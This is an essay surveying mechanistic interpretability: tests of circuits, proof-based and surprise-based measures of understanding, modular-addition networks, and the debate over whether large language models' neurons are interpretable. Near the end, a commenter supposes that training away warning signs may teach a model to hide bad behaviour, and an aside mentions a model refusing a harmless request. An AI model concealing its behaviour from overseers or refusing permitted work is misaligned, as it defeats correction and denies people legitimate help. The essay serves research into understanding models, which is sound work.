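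These scores also depend on the method of ablation. Suppose a researcher switches off a part by replacing its activation with its average over many sentences from the name task. The average preserves what those sentences have in common, for instance that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute that information. If the researcher averages over ordinary text instead, the information is lost and the same circuit may score much lower. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw a small effect of the method when they switched off one connection in a network that adds numbers. The loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ when they used zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ when they used the average.

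Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, because it checks what information each part carries as well as which parts matter. If the hypothesis is that the finder carries only the position of the repeated name, the researcher replaces its activation with one from a sentence that has different names but the same position for the repeated name. The network should still give the right answer if the hypothesis is right, but will probably do worse if the finder also carries the name itself. The researcher does this for all the parts at once, choosing replacements that should make no difference according to the hypothesis. A vague hypothesis can still pass. If someone claims only that the finder carries "everything about the sentence", no replacement is allowed, so the test can't show that the claim is wrong.

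Circuits have improved by some of these standards since 2022. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports circuits of only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. They also pass a somewhat stricter test, with averages taken over all the training text and not just the task. However, the researchers got these circuits by training new networks to have sparse connections, which is easier than explaining an existing network, and the circuits haven't passed full causal scrubbing. According to the essay, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. On this view, progress means passing harder tests over time. That seems right, but researchers have little reason to adopt a harder test, since the new result will look no more impressive than the old one.

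### Proofs that get shorter

A measure of understanding has to take into account how complicated an explanation is. Otherwise the whole network would count as a perfect explanation of itself, since it recovers all of the loss and is both faithful and complete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) accounts for complexity by turning explanations into mathematical proofs that a network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high percentage in few steps.

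Researchers trained 151 small networks to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The most obvious way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it would take far too long for a larger one.

To do better, the researchers looked at the weights and found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copy whichever number gets the most attention. They also proved that a network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler sequences made the proof far shorter. Proofs that were even shorter relied on more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's attention hardly depends on which number comes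 last.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2^30 (1.1 billion) |
| Simpler sequences only | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% | 2^14 (16,384) |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2^21 (2.1 million) | 70.2% | 2^13 (8,192) |

The last column gives the number of quantities that someone describing the network's behaviour would still have to look up rather than derive. This number falls as the proofs get shorter, which supports the idea that short proofs require understanding. But the guarantee also gets weaker, because the explanation simplifies the network and the proof has to allow for whatever the explanation ignores. Better understanding is easiest to see by comparing proofs of about the same length. One of the short proofs guaranteed only 34.9%. Using the fact that one quantity in it hardly varies raised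 the guarantee to 70.2%, with a proof of about the same length. Guarantees were also tighter for networks whose weights happened to be closer to the simple pattern that the explanation assumes.

The method gives two numbers, the proof's length and its tightness. If one proof is shorter and another is tighter, we can't say which reflects more understanding, just as we can't with the mechanic and the engineer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any explanation of a network's mechanism because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

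The main weakness of this method is that a proof must cover the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices in a network, each simplification introduced only a small error. The proof had to allow for these errors adding up in the most harmful way, although they mostly didn't. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The problem gets worse with every layer, so it is a serious obstacle to using the method on large networks.

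### Counting what is still surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, supported this work but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the decimals of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is obviously the best guess. ARC wants explanations of networks to work in the same way. An explanation should assume that a network's parts aren't coordinated unless someone has pointed out a pattern, and be open to revision when someone does. For the largest-number networks, an explanation like this estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did.

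Without a proof, there has to be some other way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. ARC adds up two kinds of surprise:

total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit and an event with a one-in-eight chance has 3. The surprise of the explanation is large if the explanation relies on many details that just happen to be so. The surprise of the behaviour given the explanation is large if the behaviour would still be unlikely when the explanation is true.

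ARC's example is a tree of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. The gates look random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so knowing this lowers the surprise of each output to log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and the total to about 106 bits.

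The tree also has a top half and a bottom half, which both feed the last gate, an OR. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a common pattern, and wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so the last gate always receives at least one TRUE.

| Facts in the explanation | Cost in bits | Surprise left | Total |
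|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of ANDs and ORs as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In the third row, someone has found the pattern of NOT gates and is one step away from the full answer, but the total has fallen by less than a tenth of a bit. A measure that correctly identifies the best explanation can therefore still be a poor guide to whether research is making progress.

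The number of bits also depends on what one assumes is possible beforehand. Saying that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit if gates can only be AND or OR, but 4 bits if all 16 possible two-input gates are equally likely. For a tree of gates, ARC says how it drew the gates at random, which gives a natural choice of probabilities. For the weights of a trained network, it is much less clear what to count as equally likely.

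Unlike the philosophers' accounts, surprise accounting offers a way to calculate how far an explanation is from full understanding. ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into choosing the network's weights during training, both measured in bits. If the total surprise is no higher, ARC calls the result full understanding. The term is narrower here than in the rest of this discussion, because ARC wants to explain a network's loss or accuracy. Someone could completely explain why a network is right 95% of the time and still have other questions about it.

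### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, which ARC offers as test cases for attempts to understand networks fully. ARC spent the most time on a family of networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of the three networks ARC discusses has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input, so it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network follows a simple formula, and checked each formula. It counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights and 4 for comparing the two coefficients in four of the regions. In each of the other two regions, the coefficients agreed to within about 1 part in 2,048, which counted for 11 bits per region. The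 total is 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly about as much selection as training applied. ARC can also use the explanation to predict the error rate almost exactly with a handful of calculations, whereas testing the network on random inputs would take tens of thousands of trials to be that precise.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat many cases together. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, and it built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

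ARC got stuck trying to understand a network with 432 weights. The network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Four others do related things, such as finding the largest number when one particular position is left out. ARC used this idea to design its own network with 22 neurons, which is right 99% of the time. But it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in its design, and the errors in its approximations grew as it looked at more complicated neurons. So it is apparently possible to know a good way to do a task without knowing how a particular network does it.

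ARC challenges readers to estimate the accuracy of this network from its weights, as precisely as they could by trying random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC says that doing this for most of the larger networks in the collection would be a major breakthrough. Several readers took up the challenge. One commenter found a formula for four of the neurons that accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their activations, but called this "far from a complete explanation". Another reader described a spiral in the activations that encodes the position of the second-largest number. The estimate ARC wants would require deducing such patterns from the weights, and neither reader claimed to have produced one.

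ARC has since succeeded with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes as precise as random trials while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It relies on the weights being random, though, and ARC is still working on extending it to trained networks, whose structure is what people want to understand.

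### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have made more progress in understanding a larger network that performs a more regular task, addition modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues trained a network with one layer of attention and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 rounds of training, it fairly suddenly got the others right too, which researchers call grokking.

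The trained network turned out to add by rotation. Imagine a clock face with 113 positions. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, as a clock hand would, and combines two of them with the formulas taught in school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

This gives the position of the hand after turning it by the first number and then by the second. The network then compares the result with every possible answer c. With w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, it calculates

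score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

The cosine is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. But for a single frequency some wrong answers come very close. For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer, 37, scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4, because its cosine is negative at two of the other frequencies.

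Nanda and colleagues tested the account by ablation. If it was right, removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output should hurt performance, and it did. When they removed everything that the last layer reads from the neurons at these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Removing all the other frequencies should do no harm, and it actually reduced the loss by 70%. The explanation therefore scores slightly more than 1 on loss recovered. This is impressive, but it also means that the explanation isn't an exact description of the network, which does something at the other frequencies that makes its answers slightly worse. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later used the same explanation as a test case for general rules about when such accounts are valid.

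Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues see what had happened during training. They went back to earlier versions of the network and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did without them. The rotation method had grown gradually from about round 1,400 to round 9,400, before performance on new pairs visibly improved. The sudden jump came afterwards, when training removed the memorised answers. However, they could not have predicted when the jump would come, and they needed the finished network to find out which frequencies to look at.

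### The pizza algorithm

Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks may not all add in the same way. According to a summary from IAIFI, an AI and physics research institute, some networks use the rotation method, which the researchers call the clock, others use a less intuitive method called the pizza, and others use something more complicated. A researcher who studied one network and assumed the rest worked the same way would have been wrong about many of them.

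A network that uses the pizza method averages the two hands on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between the tips of the hands lies in the direction halfway between them, and doubling the angle of that direction gives the angle of the sum. The difference is that the midpoint can be close to the centre of the face. The score becomes

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

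The new first factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a face with 59 positions, the size used in this work, the numbers 0 and 29 point in almost opposite directions at frequency 1. The first factor is then only 0.027, so the right answer hardly stands out from the wrong ones. The clock method doesn't have this weakness. The second explanation therefore predicts, unlike the first, that networks of this type should favor the right answer much less strongly for some pairs than for others.

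Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that both earlier teams had treated the networks' layer of neurons as a black box. Nanda and colleagues had described its inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues had tried every pair of numbers to check that the layer doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues count such a check as no understanding of the layer at all. It is the equivalent of the 141-trillion-step proof for the largest-number networks. Neither earlier team had explained how neurons that only add up weighted inputs and turn negative sums into zero could double an angle.

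Yip and colleagues found that the neurons work together to calculate an area under a curve, as students do when they approximate an integral with rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. It responds most strongly to one particular angle, and its connections to the output are shifted by almost exactly twice that angle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum of the rectangles would be

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

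where s is the halfway angle, φ is the angle of a neuron, the integral runs once round the circle, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. (It applies to one frequency at a time and leaves out the factor for the distance between the two numbers.)

Yip and colleagues used this account to prove an upper limit on the approximation's error for every pair of numbers without testing the pairs. The limit was 48% to 70% of the correct value, depending on the frequency. This is progress, because a limit of 100% would have been worthless, but the actual error was only 3% to 5%. They say they don't yet understand the arrangement of the rectangles well enough to prove a tighter limit.

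They also explained why the prediction about weak pairs had failed. The clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the network's scores and the pizza formula for only 86%, even though the network was supposed to be using the pizza method. Someone who judged the explanations by fit alone would have chosen the wrong one. Most neurons also respond weakly at double their main frequency, which adds a second term to the score, proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)). This term is largest just where the pizza method fails. For the numbers 0 and 29, for example, −cos(w(a − b)) is almost 1. The network therefore uses the pizza method but corrects its main fault, which makes the result look like the clock method.

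The researchers checked whether the account held for other networks by training 151 of them in the same way and on the same task, but from different random starting points. In 100, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the account requires. In 27 more, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. In the remaining 24, ten or more neurons were exceptions.

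## How much of a large AI model is understood, and could all of it be?

The networks that add on a circle have 512 neurons and do one task, while a large language model can have more than a million neurons and does many tasks. Researchers' estimates of how much of a large language model they understand range from less than 0.01% to about 90%.

The high figure comes from the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), in which Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main job. The low figure comes from Jacob Hilton of ARC. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best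 models, and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

These estimates can all be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic's researchers counted prompts for which they could trace part of how the model reached its answer. Cammarata counted neurons that can be described in a short phrase. Hilton meant everything that happens inside a model, including what the neurons do together, and his colleagues at ARC have a demanding standard for understanding that. They got stuck on a network with 432 weights. By their standard, even 0.01% looks too high, since 0.01% of a model with 35 billion weights is 3.5 million weights, about 8,000 times as many as in that network.

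### Tracing one answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Researchers at Anthropic use a method called circuit tracing to find out how a model arrives at a particular prediction. They first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but takes what goes into a layer and reproduces what comes out, using a few active features from a long list. They run the model and the substitute on the same prompt and add a correction wherever the two differ, so that the substitute gives exactly the model's answer. They also hold fixed the model's choices about which earlier tokens to attend to. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication, so they can calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They delete the weak links and draw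 the rest as a graph.

In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it works out the state along the way.

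This example and the estimate of a quarter both come from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers chose the prompts, so the figure doesn't mean they could explain how Claude handles a quarter of what people ask it. They add that even a successful graph captures only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The graphs don't explain the corrections, or why the model attends to some parts of the text and not others. Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, says circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on the largest models.

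Each graph also covers only one prompt. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might one day have a good explanation for each small region of the relevant text, but no explanation that holds for all of them. Nobody has ruled this out. If that happened, the next prompt might need a new explanation even after researchers had made a million graphs.

### Why neurons looked tangled

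Circuit tracing needs a substitute model because most researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons. The most famous example of the difficulty is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

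The leading explanation was superposition. A network that needs to represent more features than it has neurons can give each feature a direction, a particular pattern of activation across several neurons, and let the directions overlap a little.

Two neurons can represent three features, A, B and C, if their activations can be negative. The network represents A as the activations (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later part of the network multiplies the activations by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. When only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5. If the network then turns negative readings into zero, it gets exactly the right answer.

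Errors arise when features occur together. If A and B are both present at full strength, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If A is at full strength but B is at only 0.4, A reads 0.8 and B reads −0.1, so B disappears. Superposition therefore helps only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. It helps more in large networks, because the number of directions that barely overlap grows very quickly with the number of neurons.

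If networks work like this, studying single neurons is close to useless. The first neuron in the example takes part in all three features, and they share it only because there was room. Researchers have to find the directions before studying anything else, and sparse autoencoders are designed to find them.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

Cammarata helped produce the evidence for this view. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea. InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over a set of dog neurons and read it back out later. He now thinks they misread the circuit, because nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons. He knows of no other published circuit with this structure. He also now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

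He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding newer design improvements that help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the retrained network are easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. For example, one neuron would stand for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that small networks, being short of neurons, will pack unrelated things into the same neuron.

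This is good evidence about InceptionV1, because the prediction could have been wrong. It doesn't settle what happens in language models, which have far more to represent. For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public. Its neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In his preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% are poles he doesn't yet understand.

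He thinks most of the jobs that still look unrelated have a common origin. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These jobs would seem arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen how the neuron developed.

A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job or three depends on how the researcher defines a job. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against reading the 90% as a precise measurement. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but part of the increase probably comes from a change in what counts as one job.

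Chris Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford University, said the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, so he and Potts differ little on its status, but they differ a lot on what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Cammarata thinks researchers could then study networks directly, with no second model in between.

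### Switching off the quiet neurons

Three weeks later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata also co-wrote, provided evidence from tests of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

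For each token, the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model relies mainly on relatively few neurons for any one token. A neuron that is weakly active for one token may be essential for the next, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless.

A 2.9% rise in loss may matter more than it sounds. Bushnaq (2024), discussing sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. He estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and no model could get below 1.7, because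 text is never fully predictable. A 2.9% rise would then add 0.058, nearly a fifth of the 0.3 that better training could still remove.

The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in ordinary language. A second model, the judge, then used these descriptions in several tests. It predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, measured against random text. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do if the description is wrong about what makes the neuron fire.

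Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado only has to tell passages about Colorado from passages about anything else. Telling them from passages about Utah would be harder. The study also describes a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes, and a description that left out tornadoes would score almost as well. When a neuron rarely fires strongly, a judge can be 95% accurate and still be wrong about most of the passages it picks. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, then out of 100,000 passages the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 4,995. Errors on random text are probably rarer than that, but an accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether they are.

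In a stricter test, the researchers switched a neuron off, measured the damage, and put back activations that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way. Gao's essay proposes a similar test for whole models: replace the real activations with guessed ones and check whether the model works as well as before. A score for one neuron at a time can't show whether the errors would cancel out or add up if descriptions replaced a hundred thousand neurons at once.

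In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, reached similar conclusions about neurons by a different method, examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) uses such neurons to detect harmful text and find hidden behaviours.

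Any method that produces readable descriptions calls for some caution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions, because it tested so many regions without correcting for chance. Several kinds of interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Testing whether a description predicts new activations protects against this error much better than judging whether it sounds right, so the choice of test passages matters even more.

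### A directory of the staff

Researchers could describe most of the neurons in a large AI model and still leave most of its computation unexplained. Descriptions of individual neurons don't explain why the model produced a particular output. Similarly, a directory that accurately described the job of every employee in a government office wouldn't explain why the office turned down a citizen's application.

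Part of the gap is sheer number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's measure to 23 open models, asking how many neurons each must keep per token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each of four families of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
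|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Spending one minute on each of the 286,000 neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma model would take more than two years of full-time work. Those neurons also form about 41 billion pairs whose interactions might matter. A person could follow the gist of how the model produced an answer without studying all of this, and circuit tracing already provides that gist for some prompts.

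The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, so each expert's neurons received only a narrow range of text. Sorting the same tokens with a standard statistical method made the neurons look almost as selective. It is unclear whether this holds for the model Goodfire tested, because its router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

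The connections between neurons are harder to interpret than the neurons. Layers pass information through the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. This list has far fewer entries than the layers have things to pass on. Linsefors thinks, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), that superposition happens in the residual stream and that the neurons are mostly free of it, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but the connections would still be hard to interpret.

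*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Anthropic's Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), describes how the tangle makes a network hard to read like a computer program. In the example with three features and two neurons, whatever writes A also lowers the reading for B by half a point, although nothing in the task connects A with B. Such connections are useless or slightly harmful side effects of features sharing space, but in the weights they look like part of the mechanism. Features that never occur together in real text can have a large weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers saw many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. They would have to work out which connections the model uses before reading the wiring, and Turner and colleagues were still studying how to do that in a model with one layer.

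Parts of a model can also behave differently together than they do alone. Researchers can push a model towards a behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained two vectors that each steered a model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated task. He also trained a single vector that steered towards four different tasks at four different strengths. His result shows that correct descriptions of two parts can fail to predict what they do together, though it doesn't show that such vectors are common in ordinary use, because he went looking for them. Cammarata himself says it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

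The results may also not hold for text unlike anything in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous critic testingthewaters asks which passages Goodfire used. People study the insides of models largely to foresee harmful behaviour in new situations, so the critic would like to see tests on gibberish, rare tokens known to make models behave strangely, and prompts designed to get round safety training. An explanation should also tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn from reading the prompt. That is a fair minimum, and 95% accuracy against random text doesn't show that an explanation meets it.

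### Should anyone aim for all of it?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the goal to a medical scanner precise enough to fully reveal what goes on inside a model. Gao defends this goal, which he calls ambitious interpretability. He compares today's methods to looking for a fault in a program by printing a value here and there. Each attempt yields a little information, and the picture may be misleading. With a debugger, which shows the program's inner state as it runs, a programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

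Gao's other reason is that future models will probably differ a lot from current ones, so engineers who make a model safer without knowing why their method works won't know when it is about to stop working. One of his commenters adds that tools that only detect signs of bad behaviour become less useful as people act on those signs. Training a model until the signs disappear may only teach it to hide them, whereas an engineer who understood the cause of the behaviour could remove it.

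By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the past year, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team now picks problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, works on them directly, and judges progress by whether it solves them. It accepts an understanding with large gaps if that understanding helps. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin explains that Nanda has changed his mind and now thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead, because the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level.

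That argument is about time, but Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general one in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to compress something so big into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would study models from the top down, starting with patterns across the whole network rather than with neurons and circuits.

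In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers this scepticism by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study without being discouraged. He is right that AI researchers have better access to their subject than biologists do. But Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think the problem is a lack of access, and biologists still argue about the 302-neuron worm despite having its wiring diagram. Biologists would also readily say that they don't expect to understand an organism completely, so Potts's comparison supports ambitious research but gives little reason to expect full understanding.

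The two camps may disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Gao wants researchers to start with small models built to be readable, and hopes they will learn how to interpret GPT-2 by first fully interpreting GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT language models. A critic who replied to him liked most of this work and wanted it to continue, but objected to the goal.

### Does one person have to hold it all?

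The critic starts with a natural definition of understanding a system, which is that some specific person can answer any question about it without handing the question to another system. The critic argues that this is impossible because the world is very detailed and AI models take on much of that detail, which is more than a person can hold.

Gao could reply that the person may take as long as they like over each question and need only keep in mind the details that bear on it. The critic thinks this doesn't help, because to be sure of the answer, the person has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, and they would again have to hold the whole model in mind to do that.

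This step doesn't follow, because an argument can cover every detail of a network without anyone having every detail in mind. Suppose a circuit puts one answer 4 points ahead of its nearest rival, and the rest of the network together can shift that gap by at most 3. Then the answer stays the same whatever the rest of the network does. A computer can add up the millions of contributions, and a person only has to understand why the total is an upper limit on the shift. The shorter proofs about the largest-number networks take a similar approach.

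So the critic hasn't shown that full understanding of this kind is impossible in principle. The objection is still strong in practice, because the limits researchers can prove are often far larger than the actual errors, even in tiny networks. The argument would be useless, for example, if the rest of a large model shifted the gap by 0.2 but the best provable limit were 40.

No short argument could settle some other questions, such as which of two obscure villages the model would rank as larger. Someone has to look up the answer by running the model or finding the relevant neurons. It seems a person who needs to do this can still understand the model, just as a librarian can understand a catalogue without knowing what is in every book. But if full understanding requires an answer to every question, it has to allow the person some help.

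Without proofs, Gao's side can rely on careful arguments that hidden structure is unlikely. The critic is less hopeful about these arguments than before, citing self-repair by backup parts and attention heads that push against the right answer. The critic also objects to still calling this approach ambitious, since it now promises only a more reliable partial understanding than rival approaches do. The objection to the word seems correct, but a more reliable partial understanding is worth having, and the techniques that might provide it differ from those that DeepMind's team favours.

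### Explanations that nobody has read

The critic's definition rules out handing the question to another system, which interpretability researchers have already begun to do. At Goodfire, agents run the experiments and write the descriptions, and another model tests them. The largest Gemma model has about 1.3 million neurons. At a minute each, one person working full time would need more than ten years to read a description of every neuron, so no person would ever read most of them.

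Whether anyone then understands the model depends on how people use the collection. An engineer who wants to know why the model refused a harmless request could ask an agent to find the relevant neurons and explain how they led to the refusal. If she can follow the explanation, put it in her own words and predict which other requests the model will refuse, she has the abilities that Hills lists, even though an agent found the explanation. If the agent only tells her that it checked the model and found nothing dangerous, she has an oracle. She may have good reason to believe it, but she understands the model no better than before.

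This differs somewhat from the ordinary division of labour. No engineer knows every part of an airliner, but each part has someone who knows it and can be held responsible for it. When a machine has written a million descriptions, there may be nobody who knows the part that was described wrongly or can be held responsible for the mistake.

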